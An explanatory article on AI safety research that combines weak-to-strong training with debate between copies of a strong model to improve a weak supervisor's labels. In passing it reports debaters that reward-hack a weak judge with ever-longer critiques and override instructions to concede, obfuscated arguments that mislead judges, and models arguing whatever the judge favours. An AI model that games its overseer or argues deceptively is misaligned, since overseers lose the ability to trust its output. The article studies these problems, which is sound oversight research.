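# Using debate between copies of a strong AI model to improve a weak supervisor's training labels

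## Supervising a strong model with a weak one, and why debate was added

Weak-to-strong training is an experimental method in AI safety research. A small language model labels a set of examples, researchers train a larger, more capable model on those labels, and then they measure how much of the larger model's ability comes through. The small model stands in for a human supervisor, and the large one for a future AI system that knows more than its supervisors. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) added a step in which two copies of the large model argue for opposite answers and the small model reads the argument before labeling the examples. This step combined research on weak-to-strong training with research on debate, which had developed separately.

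Both lines of research start from the same difficulty with labels. Developers adapt a language model to a task by fine-tuning it. They start with a pretrained model, which has already learned from a very large body of text, and continue its training on a smaller set of examples, each paired with the answer they want, called its label. For chat assistants, much of the training signal comes from human raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they rate the model's responses, and training makes the highly rated behaviour more common.

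Training a model on human ratings works only as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human could reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, described the difficulty of the tasks AI can do as rising steadily, while the difficulty of the tasks people can evaluate stays roughly flat. Once AI can do tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate, the ratings contain errors that the raters cannot see.

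### Three models and one ratio

In 2023, nobody could test how well a human supervises a superhuman model, because no such model existed and there would have been no answer key to grade it with. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman model, on tasks whose correct answers they knew.

Their experiment trains three models. First, they fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels, the known correct answers, to make the weak supervisor. Its predictions on new examples, including its mistakes, become the weak labels. Next, they fine-tune a large pretrained model on only the weak labels to make the strong student. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. This copy's accuracy is the strong ceiling, which shows how well the large model can do with perfect supervision.

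The student usually lands somewhere between the weak supervisor and the ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, expresses how far up it got:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 75%, and the ceiling model 80%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 15/20, or 75%. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 100%, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

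However, PGR does not show how large the gap is. If the weak supervisor scores 88% and the ceiling is 90%, a student at 89% has a PGR of 50%, and a half-point error in measuring the student's accuracy changes that figure by 25 points. PGR is most informative when the weak and strong models differ widely in accuracy.

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested the models on 22 public language datasets covering topics such as commonsense reasoning, ethics and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. Results were worse on chess puzzles, where PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and exceeded 40% only when the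 two models were close in size.

The worst results came from reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of several chatbot replies a person would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. RLHF depends on such predictions, and Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

Those figures are for plain weak-to-strong training. On the language datasets, researchers also tried adding a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradict the weak label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For small students, it did slightly worse than plain training.

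The basic effect also appears with other models. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, had Qwen1.5 0.5B supervise Llama 3 8B and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. Raising the PGR reliably has been harder. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a pair of small Qwen models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as autonomous researchers, then reached 0.97 in five more days. The copies' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, so a high PGR on one pair of models is only weak evidence about another pair.

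### How a student can beat its teacher, and how it can fail to

It is odd that this works, because training pushes the student to reproduce the weak labels, and a student that reproduced them perfectly, errors included, would have a PGR of zero.

Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that the strong model already knows most of what it needs. A model that can write complicated code presumably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. Training on the weak labels then only has to pick out the right concept, without teaching a new skill. The strong model already has a concept of whether an answer is correct, and that concept fits most of the labels. A concept that matched the weak model's particular confusions would fit the labels even better, but the strong model may not already have one. EleutherAI put the same idea in terms of prior and evidence.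 The labels are better evidence for the weak model's habits than for the truth, but the strong model's prior favours the truth so strongly that it can still learn the truth.

Theorists have since proposed other mechanisms. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts the earlier ones by the advantage they give the student: more capacity than the teacher, different regularization (constraints that keep a model from fitting its data too closely), or training that stops before the student has learned the teacher's errors. It then studies a student with none of these advantages, in linear regression. This student is limited by the number of labelled examples, and with too few it cannot reproduce the teacher exactly.

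A student can still copy its supervisor's mistakes, and Burns and colleagues tested how much this risk depends on the kind of mistake. They built weak supervisors that used only some of the strong model's internal features, so the student could simulate them perfectly. These students barely improved on their supervisors. The researchers then made equally accurate labels by flipping true labels at random. Students trained on these did far better than their labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn and average out over many examples. In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question stating the weak label, which made imitation trivial. The average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

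Two sets of labels with equal accuracy can therefore produce very different students. Researchers trying to improve the labels, by debate or otherwise, need to check what kinds of errors remain as well as how many were removed.

The length of training also matters. When the gap between the models was large, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's true accuracy rise and then fall during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak raised PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks, but they could find the peak only by looking at the true labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) mathematically derives a similar pattern for small image-type networks with plentiful data, in which the student first corrects the teacher's labels and overtraining can then undo some of the gain.

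Burns and colleagues warned that their setup probably makes the method look more effective than it is, for two reasons. Pretraining teaches large models a great deal about how people think and write, so a superhuman model may be much better at imitating a human supervisor than GPT-4 is at imitating a small language model. The strong models' pretraining text also very likely included questions similar to the test questions, such as simple science questions, whereas superhuman knowledge may not appear in any text and may be harder to draw out.

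### Debate as a way to strengthen the supervisor

Plain weak-to-strong training leaves the supervisor as it is and relies on the student to generalize well. Scalable oversight methods instead strengthen the supervisor, often with help from AI, so that it can judge systems more capable than itself. For example, a person might ask one model to criticise another's answer, or split a hard question into pieces small enough to check. These methods usually rely on some helpful feature of the task, most often that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Sang and colleagues thought it too optimistic to expect that a supervisor with this kind of help would keep up as models improve.

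Debate is one of the oldest of these proposals. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described it as a game between two AI agents. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. In their proposal, a human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

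Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed all these considerations alone but can weigh each one when it comes up. They compared this to Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a professional's move but can count the score once two professionals have finished the game.

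The proposal in "AI safety via debate" depends on its central claim, that in a debate between two agents "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Complexity theory supports an idealized version of this idea. A judge with limited (polynomial) computing time can settle the class of problems known as NP by checking a single agent's answer, and can settle PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger, by judging a debate between perfect players.

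Irving and colleagues also ran one small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

They said that whether the central claim is true in a given setting is an empirical question, and later work has given reasons to doubt it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews several. A dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, one so tangled that an honest opponent cannot find the false step and show it to the judge. Debate may also help only judges above some minimum level of ability. In one study, debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4 as the debater.

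*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) raises a different objection, that most experiments do not test the claim as worded. Lying requires the speaker to believe the statement is false, but experimenters assign each debater a side, and a model on the wrong side may well believe what it argues. These experiments instead measure whether a wrong answer is harder to defend than to attack. That is still the property a supervisor needs to get better labels from a debate.

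### Two proposals to join the approaches

Burns and colleagues had already described their approach as complementary to scalable oversight. Their co-author Jan Leike described how the two might be combined in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (December 2023). He reasoned that either approach would be enough if it worked perfectly, but that in practice developers would use some of each.

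Leike listed eight combinations, including "Debate + W2SG" (weak-to-strong generalization). In this one, people judge debates, and developers use the best available weak-to-strong technique to train their most powerful model on the verdicts, so that it can judge new debates that no person has read. Irving and colleagues had already suggested training a model to predict human verdicts, because human time is expensive, but they assumed that the predictor could be less capable than the debaters. Leike proposed using the strongest model instead, although he disliked relying on generalization that nobody can check.

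Ansh Radhakrishnan's post *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* came to a similar view at about the same time. Ordinary machine learning assumes a labeller more capable than the model that learns from the labels. Scalable oversight aims to restore that condition, while weak-to-strong methods are meant to work without it. Radhakrishnan called the two approaches orthogonal, meaning that work on one does not get in the way of work on the other. He urged researchers to mix them freely and, when they used only one, to compare it with the other as a baseline. In one of his examples, a human rater asks the model to criticise both of its responses before choosing between them, and the reward model learns only from the choices the rater felt sure about.

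He also explained why hardly anyone had done this. Research on generalization is most interesting when the gap between the two models is large, but oversight research needs a weak model that can at least follow basic instructions, and in late 2023 models were only just good enough for that. A supervisor with GPT-2's computing budget was far weaker than GPT-4, which suited Burns and colleagues, but it could not have understood a debate. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) have since found the same kind of limit by experiment. Debate helped all but the weakest pairings of debater and judge.

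Lang and colleagues accepted this limit when they built their combined method, and left out the GPT-2 models because of it. Leaving them out narrows the gap between supervisor and student, which makes the experiment a looser analogy to people supervising superhuman systems and makes the PGR more sensitive to small errors.

Their design also differs from Leike's in how it uses debate. In Leike's version, the strong model learns to judge from debate transcripts labeled with human verdicts. Lang and colleagues instead give the transcript to the weak model, which reads it together with the question and estimates how likely the proposed answer is to be correct. The strong student trains on the question and that estimate, so it can later answer questions without a debate. Debate can therefore help the student only by changing the labels. It also lets the strong model influence the labels that will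 train it.

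## How two copies of the strong model write the debate

Lang and colleagues train their student in four steps. First, two copies of Qwen-14B, an open model from Alibaba with about 14 billion parameters, write a short debate about every item in a dataset. Several copies of the smaller Qwen-7B then train on true labels, with each item and its debate as input. Next, these small models read the debates about new items, and the average of their predictions becomes the weak label for each item. Finally, Qwen-14B trains on the weak labels and becomes the strong student. The small models' only help from the strong model is the text of the debates, so poor debates limit what the later steps can gain.

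### Three speeches per item

The experiments use SciQ (science exam questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), CosmosQA (reading questions that call for common sense) and AnthropicHH (human preferences between chatbot replies). Lang and colleagues turn each of these four datasets into items that a model can mark correct or incorrect. They pair a multiple-choice question with its right answer to make one item and with a wrong answer to make another, and they keep equal numbers of both. For example, an item might contain the question of what people use to lift large masses of scrap iron and the proposed answer "electromagnets".

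Two copies of Qwen-14B argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and Lang and colleagues assign the sides at random. Both copies have the same learned parameters, so they have the same knowledge. They differ only in their instructions and in the random sampling of their words.

The debate has three turns. Debater A receives the question, the proposed answer and an instruction to argue for its side. Debater B receives the same material plus A's speech, with instructions to argue the opposite case and list flaws in A's argument. A then reads both speeches and writes a counterargument. Lang and colleagues keep all three speeches as a transcript, which the small models later read.

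The debaters are copies of pretrained Qwen-14B, steered only by these prompts and not trained to debate, so no reward pushes them towards honesty or winning.

### The electromagnet debate

Lang and colleagues print one debate in full, about the electromagnet item. The proposed answer is correct, and A defends it.

A opens with four numbered points totaling about 70 words. It restates the answer as fact, then explains that current in a coil of wire around an iron or steel core creates a magnetic field, which attracts magnetic materials and lifts them without contact.

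B replies with nine points in about 155 words. It repeats A's account of the coil and the current word for word. It then claims that the field is too weak to lift large masses, and that people instead use electromagnets to hold and manipulate magnetic materials. It criticizes A for assuming that electromagnets lift heavy objects and for not addressing "the fact" that they are too weak to do so.

A closes in about 35 words, saying that B's argument is flawed because it wrongly assumes that electromagnets hold and manipulate things rather than lift them.

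A's rebuttal is weaker than Lang and colleagues suggest. They say this debate supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because A "convincingly" exposes B's false statements. But A contradicts B without giving a reason and ignores B's claim about strength, the only one that could decide the question. A also makes a false claim, since a crane's magnet does hold its load. A better debater would have mentioned scrapyards, or asked how a magnet could hold a roll of steel that it is too weak to lift.

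A reader who knows nothing about electromagnets can still learn from this debate. Both sides agree on how the device works, and their shared explanation makes the proposed answer plausible. The debate narrows the dispute to whether the magnet is strong enough. A reader who has seen a scrapyard crane can settle that at once, but other readers have only two confident assertions to go on, and the speech containing the false one is more than twice as long as either of the true side's speeches. The transcript will mislead readers who trust length or an assured tone.

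The researchers picked this single debate as an illustration, so it cannot show how often the debater arguing the true side gives the better reasons.

### Assigned or chosen sides

Because the copies are assigned opposite sides, every item gets a case for and a case against, even when both copies would give the same answer if asked directly. This also means that one copy is always arguing for something false.

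In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model works out its own answer and defends it, and a second model, the critic, decides whether to agree. In open debate, a format from 2024, one debater picks a side and the other has to oppose it.

When a strong critic is free to agree or disagree, the reader can learn what a more capable model thinks from that decision alone and follow it without weighing any argument. When sides are assigned at random, the reader learns nothing from which debater defends which answer, so anything a small model gains from the debates of Lang and colleagues has to come from the content of the speeches. This makes their format a stricter test of argument, but it also discards a useful signal when the strong model is usually right.

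The content may still favour the truth if models argue better for what they believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tested this with four commercial models on moral dilemmas and contested opinions. The models won more often when their side matched the view they had given beforehand. However, when another model compared single arguments from the same debater, it rated those against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. A reader who rewards well-made arguments could therefore choose the wrong side. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment could not measure whether judges got closer to the truth.

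In the same experiment, models that could choose their side and had a description of the judge often defended the view they expected the judge to hold instead of their own.

Assigning sides causes a different problem with models tuned to be truthful. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and worried that the two would drift towards the same position in different words, so they required each speech to reason consistently from the debater's general stance. A pretrained model like Qwen-14B hasn't been tuned this way, so it should be less likely to abandon a false side, but pretrained models also follow instructions less reliably. Sang and colleagues, who also used an untuned Qwen model and steered it with examples in the prompt, named this as one likely reason why their debates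 did not help.

### Taking turns or speaking at once

In Lang and colleagues' format, B reads A's speech before writing its own. In many other experiments, both debaters write at the same time, so each sees only the speeches from earlier rounds.

Turn-taking can favour whoever speaks second. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* ran debates with and without turn-taking, giving each debater three speeches. When the models took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker far more often than expected by chance in all but one match-up. The second speaker could answer all three of the opponent's speeches and had the last word.

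With three turns in total, A has the advantage of speaking twice and having the last word, while B has the advantage of reading A's case before committing to anything. Lang and colleagues do not report which position does better. Because they assign sides at random, any positional advantage should help the false side about as often as the true one, which would make the labels noisier without biasing them towards "correct" or "incorrect".

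Simultaneous speeches let researchers cancel the effect directly, by showing the judge the same debate in both orders. Carro and colleagues do this, and so get 200 debates from 100 pairs of claims. Swapping the order makes no sense when B's speech is a reply to A's. But simultaneous opening speeches cannot answer each other, so each debater needs a second speech to criticise its opponent. This makes four speeches, where Lang and colleagues need three.

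### Prompted debaters and trained ones

Others had trained models to win debates before Lang and colleagues published. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, then had it debate itself. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers continued the debate from each one to the end. A judge model then rated its confidence in the debater's side, and training made the model more likely to produce the speech that led to higher confidence. The researchers never gave the debaters the true labels.

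The questions were about short stories that only the debaters could read, so the judge depended on the passages they quoted. During training, the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a model in the same way to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such gain in accuracy. The trained debaters also quoted about twice as many words as before, which may explain part of the improvement.

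Rebuttal seems to have contributed almost nothing to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time on debates and 75% of the time on pairs of speeches whose writers had never seen each other's arguments. One-round debates, in which neither side could answer the other, did as well as two-round ones. This matters for the debates of Lang and colleagues, where two of the three speeches are partly or wholly rebuttal. In the electromagnet debate, too, the useful part is the explanation in the first speech, and the closing rebuttal adds no reason to believe it.

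Training debaters to win also teaches them to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this. With these limits, debate training worked better than training on the weak judge's verdicts alone, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

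Kenton and colleagues had also told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward went up whenever the judge rejected the solution. By late in training, the reward had overridden the instruction, and the critic rarely conceded anything.

Prompted debaters are under no such pressure, since they have no reward to pursue. But the prompts printed in Lang and colleagues' paper set no word limit, and B's speech in the electromagnet debate is about 150 words long, while Carro and colleagues allow only 100. The main drawback of skipping the training is that Qwen-14B is a modest debater and nothing in the pipeline improves it.

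Later work suggests that leaving the debaters untrained may matter less than it seems. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment generated many candidate speeches for each debate and selected the ones that did best with the judge, as a substitute for training. Adding a critic generally made the chosen answers more accurate, but selecting the critic's strongest speeches made almost no further difference. The test covered only 28 questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main debater. That model argues far better than Qwen-14B from a prompt alone, so a weak debater might still gain from training.

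### Why three turns, and what they cost

Lang and colleagues chose three turns because that is the shortest debate in which each side can criticise the other, B in the second turn and A in the third. They also tried four, five and six turns on SciQ and AnthropicHH, and the student's accuracy fell steadily after three. They attribute the drop to the Qwen-14B debaters, which lose track of the transcript as it grows and stop following their instructions.

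Three-turn debates gave 92.6% accuracy on SciQ and 50.2% on AnthropicHH, and longer debates lowered accuracy by well under one point on either dataset. Even the ceiling model scored only 50.8% on AnthropicHH, so all the scores there are close to chance.

The experiment also can't separate the effects of poor debating and poor reading. A longer debate gives Qwen-7B more text to read, and the student's accuracy would fall whether the debaters or Qwen-7B struggled. The earlier attempt by Sang and colleagues gives some reason to suspect poor reading. Their small model saw only the speeches from the latest round, so it did not have more to read as the debate went on. Its accuracy rose from 64.2% after one round to 66.7% after three, still below the 67.6% it reached with no debate. Lang and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by letting the debaters continue to six turns and showing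 the small models only the last three speeches.

They did not try one or two turns either, so their results don't show whether the final rebuttal helps. Elasky and colleagues found that, for recent models, rebuttals add little to a single critique.

Each extra turn adds a speech for every item in the dataset, because the debates have to cover all of it. Lang and colleagues sample at most 20,000 items per dataset. The small models train on half of them and label the other half, and they read debates in both halves. Three speeches for each of 20,000 items makes 60,000 speeches. The full method uses four separately generated sets of transcripts, because averaging the small models works better when they have read different debates. This brings the total to 240,000 speeches. If a typical debate is 260 words long, like the electromagnet debate, that is about 21 million words for one dataset. Six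 turns would double the number of speeches.

Plain weak-to-strong training doesn't require generating debates, and Lang and colleagues list the extra computation as a limitation. However, the finished student answers without a debate, so this computation is needed only once. Optimising the debaters takes much more. Lang and colleagues generate 12 speeches per item across all four sets, while Arcadia Alignment's search for the best speeches took about 52,500 model outputs, costing roughly $500, for a single question.

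## How the weak model is trained to read the debate and label data

Once every item has a debate, Lang and colleagues train the small model, Qwen-7B, on the debates and the items' true labels, so it can learn which arguments tend to go with correct answers. About a year earlier, Sang and colleagues gave debates to a small model without this training, and its labels got worse.

### Training on one half and labeling the other

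The first half of each dataset is for training and the second is for labeling, with up to 10,000 items in each half. Let x be an item and t the transcript of its debate. The true label y is 1 if the proposed answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The weak model W reads x followed by t and returns W(x, t), its estimate of the probability that y = 1. A weak model that reads no debate estimates this probability from x alone.

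Qwen-7B normally predicts the next word of a text. To make it return a probability instead, Lang and colleagues add a classification head, a small final layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into two scores. If a is the score for "correct" and b the score for "incorrect", then

W(x, t) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point for "correct" gives about 0.73.

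The weak model trains on the first half of the data, using the true labels. For each item, the cross-entropy loss is −log W(x, t) if the answer is correct and −log(1 − W(x, t)) if it is not. This loss rises steeply for confident mistakes. It is 0.92 when the model gives a wrong answer a 60% chance of being correct, and 2.30 when it gives a 90% chance. The average loss is lowest when the model's estimates match the real frequencies, so if 70% of the items it can't tell apart are correct, its best estimate for each of them is 0.7. The model goes through this data twice in batches of 32 items, which comes to about 625 updates for a full-sized dataset.

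The trained model then labels the second half. It could not usefully label the first half, because it has already seen those answers and may have memorized some, which would make its judgment look better than it is. Lang and colleagues keep the estimates as probabilities, known as soft labels, instead of rounding them to "correct" or "incorrect". An estimate of 0.55 therefore pulls the student only slightly towards "correct", much less than an estimate of 0.95 would.

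The paper does not report how accurate the debate-trained weak model's labels are. The weak accuracy it does report, 90.0% on SciQ, is for a Qwen-7B trained without debates, so the effect of the debates shows only in the student's accuracy. Labels from a single debate-trained weak model helped the student a little at most. The student scored 91.7% on SciQ, against 91.5% for plain weak-to-strong training. It also gained 0.2 points each on BoolQ and CosmosQA, and nothing on AnthropicHH. The full method reached 92.6% on SciQ by averaging four weak models that had read different debates.

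### What the true labels teach

Qwen-7B's pretraining data included many kinds of arguments, but it didn't show how often Qwen-14B is right when it states something without hedging. Qwen-7B can learn this from the first half of the data, which contains thousands of Qwen-14B's debates with the correct answers.

A weak model that favors long speeches would get the electromagnet item wrong, for example. If long speeches defend false answers about as often as true ones across the training half, length does not help predict the label, and training makes the model rely on it less. If speeches that explain a mechanism usually defend true answers, training makes the model rely more on such explanations.

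Training also teaches the weak model when to keep its own answer. In a hypothetical example, suppose the model is confident about half the items and unsure about the rest. It is right on 85% of the items it is confident about and 55% of the others, so without debates it labels 70% of items correctly. In each debate, one side sounds more convincing, and that side is right 60% of the time, regardless of the model's own answer.

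By Bayes' rule, the reader should multiply the odds from its own opinion by the odds that the better-sounding side is right, here 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the reader gives the proposed answer a 15% chance but the speech in its favour sounds better, the odds of 15 to 85 become 22.5 to 85, or 21%, so the reader still rejects the answer. On a shaky item, where it gave the answer 45%, the same step raises the probability to 55%, and the reader switches sides. The reader therefore keeps its firm opinions, which are right 85% of the time, and on shaky items follows the better-sounding side, which is right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy rises from 70% to 72.5%.

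If the reader treats the better-sounding side as right 90% of the time, it multiplies that side's odds by 9, so the firm 15% becomes 61% and the shaky 45% becomes 88%. It then picks the better-sounding side on every item, and its accuracy falls to 60%, ten points below its accuracy without the debate. Many of its wrong labels are also confident, and those do the most harm to a student trained on probabilities.

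Both readers saw the same debates. The first had the advantage of knowing the 60% figure, which a reader can learn from items with true labels. A reader that only follows a prompt has to rely on whatever trust in arguments it learned elsewhere. If the debates are worthless, training can teach the model to give them almost no weight, so they should do a trained reader little harm.

The example simplifies the real case by assuming that the debaters' errors are unrelated to the reader's. But Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B come from the same family and probably share some misconceptions, so the arguments may be least reliable on the items where the reader most needs them.

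### A prompted reader that did worse with debates

Sang and colleagues also used SciQ. Their weak model, Qwen-1.8B-Chat, was already tuned to follow instructions, and they did not train it on the task. Two copies of the pretrained Qwen-7B wrote the debates, and a third became the student. The weak model read the last explanation from each side and replied "Yes" if it thought the proposed answer was correct and "No" otherwise.

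| | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the student |
|---|---|---|
| No debate | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| One round | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Two rounds | 66.2% | 82.2% |
| Three rounds | 66.7% | 82.2% |

Debate lowered the accuracy of both the labels and the student at every length. The labels' 3.4-point drop after one round is hard to attribute to chance, but the other differences are small. Sang and colleagues use a test set of 2,000 items elsewhere in the paper, and at that size an accuracy near 67% has a standard error of about one point. The labels after three rounds may therefore be no worse than those without debate, and the student's accuracy barely changed in any condition. The experiment is good evidence that these debates did not help, but weaker evidence that they did lasting harm.

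Sang and colleagues report one failure. The question is what organic chemistry studies, and the proposed answer, "hydrogen", is wrong. The explanation in favour is that hydrogen, though not always counted as organic, is the most abundant element in living organisms. The explanation against is that organic chemistry studies compounds that contain carbon. After reading both, the chat model answered "Yes", accepting the wrong answer.

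The reader correctly rejected "hydrogen" when given the same question without the debate, and the debate also contained the decisive fact. The case for hydrogen gives no reason to think that organic chemistry is about hydrogen. Its one fact that sounds relevant is true if one counts atoms, but doesn't bear on the question. The reader still gave this weak argument more weight than the good argument and its own answer without the debate, as the over-trusting reader does in the numerical example.

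The prompts may have contributed. The explanation in favour of the proposed answer always came first, so any tendency to side with the first speaker would have pushed the model towards "Yes". The debate prompt also demanded a bare "Yes" or "No", while the plain prompt let the model explain itself. That second difference probably matters less than it seems to, at least in the hydrogen case, because there the model gave its verdict before the explanation. (The explanation was partly wrong too, as it described organic compounds as carbon bonded to atoms other than hydrogen.)

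Sang and colleagues drew 2,500 items labelled "Yes" and 2,500 labelled "No" for the student's training data, regardless of how often the chat model gave each answer. This balance would have hidden any lean towards "Yes" in the chat model's answers.

Their instructions to the debaters were also unusual. After the first round, the prompt told each debater to treat the other's explanation as additional information and update its own, and didn't ask for a rebuttal. Sang and colleagues say the later rounds produced more concise and focused conclusions, which would explain why the labels improved from round to round. But a debater that adopts its opponent's points may also stop attacking them, and then the reader never learns why the false side is wrong.

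### Checking their two explanations

Sang and colleagues offered two reasons for the failure. First, the debaters were base models that had trouble following instructions, and the longer input was too much for a reader with 1.8 billion parameters. Second, SciQ has objective answers, whereas they thought debate was better suited to subjective reasoning.

The second reason has not held up well. Lang and colleagues got their largest gain in accuracy on SciQ, a dataset of science questions, where debate added 1.1 points over plain weak-to-strong training. Scores on their one preference dataset, AnthropicHH, were too close to chance to support the idea that debate works better on subjective questions. The theory behind debate also suggests the opposite, because an opponent can expose a false claim most easily when there is a fact to check it against.

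The debaters' lack of tuning doesn't fully explain the failure either, since Lang and colleagues also used an untuned model, Qwen-14B. That model is twice the size of Sang and colleagues' debaters and may follow instructions better, so debate quality could still account for some of the difference.

Lang and colleagues agree that small models struggle with long transcripts, and they trained several of them for this reason. But Sang and colleagues' reader went wrong on the hydrogen case, where the two explanations come to about 50 words, compared with about 260 in the electromagnet transcript. The reader did benefit from added text that was not an argument, since background knowledge written by the same Qwen-7B raised the accuracy of its labels to 74.9%. The reader seems to have lacked a way to weigh two texts that contradict each other.

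Training on true labels supplies that, which plausibly explains why debate did better in the later study. The comparison can't prove this, because the studies also differ in almost every other way.

| | Sang and colleagues | Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Qwen-1.8B-Chat, prompted | Qwen-7B, trained on true labels |
| Its SciQ accuracy without debate | 67.6% | 90.0% |
| Debaters | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B |
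| Form of the debate | Both sides explain, then revise | Sides take turns and rebut |
| What the reader sees | Last explanation from each side | All three speeches |
| Labels | "Yes" or "No" | Probabilities |
| Readers per item | One | Four, averaged |

Any of the factors in these rows could matter. The larger reader, for instance, could already answer most of the questions, so it needed the debates less and had more knowledge to check them against. Averaging accounts for most of the gain that Lang and colleagues report.

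Neither group ran the cleaner test of holding the debates fixed and changing only the reader. Researchers could do this by giving Lang and colleagues' SciQ transcripts to two copies of Qwen-7B, one prompted and one trained to read them, and comparing each with a copy prompted or trained the same way but without debates.

### Trained and prompted readers on the same debates

*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, a LessWrong post, comes closest to that test. It uses questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering subjects from mathematics to law, with the choices cut down to the right answer and the most plausible wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4o debated over three turns, each arguing for one answer. The weak models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, trained on 500 debates labeled with the correct answers. For comparison, "blind" versions trained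 on the same 500 questions and answers without the debates. The evaluation used 1,000 new questions, with each debate shown in both orders.

GPT-3.5 trained on debates scored 73.15%, against 69.2% for its blind version. GPT-4o mini scored 79.25%, against 73.0%. Training on true labels teaches a model about the subject and the style of question as well as about arguments, so a trained reader should beat an untrained one even if the debates are worthless. The blind versions control for this because they had the same subject training but no debates.

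Reading debates did not make up for the lack of training, since untrained GPT-3.5 never reached the blind version's 69.2%, whichever model wrote the debates. The post doesn't give the untrained model's accuracy without debates, so we can't tell whether the debates helped or harmed it.

One of the post's negative results supports the account of trust given above. Debate did not help when the judges trained on debates from models of mixed ability, from GPT-3.5 up to GPT-4o. The post suggests that the judges may have learned to ignore the debates, which would be sensible if bad arguments were common in the training data and the judges could not easily tell them from good ones.

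Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* found a similar benefit in a different setting, where the questions were about stories that only the debaters could read. A judge based on Claude 2 was trained on the arguments together with the right answers, and its accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A blind judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, went from 67.2% to 67.0%, because it could only memorize answers, which didn't help on new stories. The first judge's improvement therefore came from reading arguments better. However, software marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story, and the judge was instructed to trust only those. Qwen-7B has no such help, because nothing in the debates of Lang and colleagues has been checked.

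Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on human verdicts about earlier debates and consultancies. In a consultancy, a single model argues for one answer with no opponent. They trained the judge because an untrained one, GPT-4 Turbo, gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant argued for the correct answer only half the time. Training made the judge more accurate and better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities came closer to how often it was right. Calibration matters for weak-to-strong training because the student learns from the probabilities themselves, so an overconfident judge can supply worse labels than a calibrated one that picks the right side equally often.

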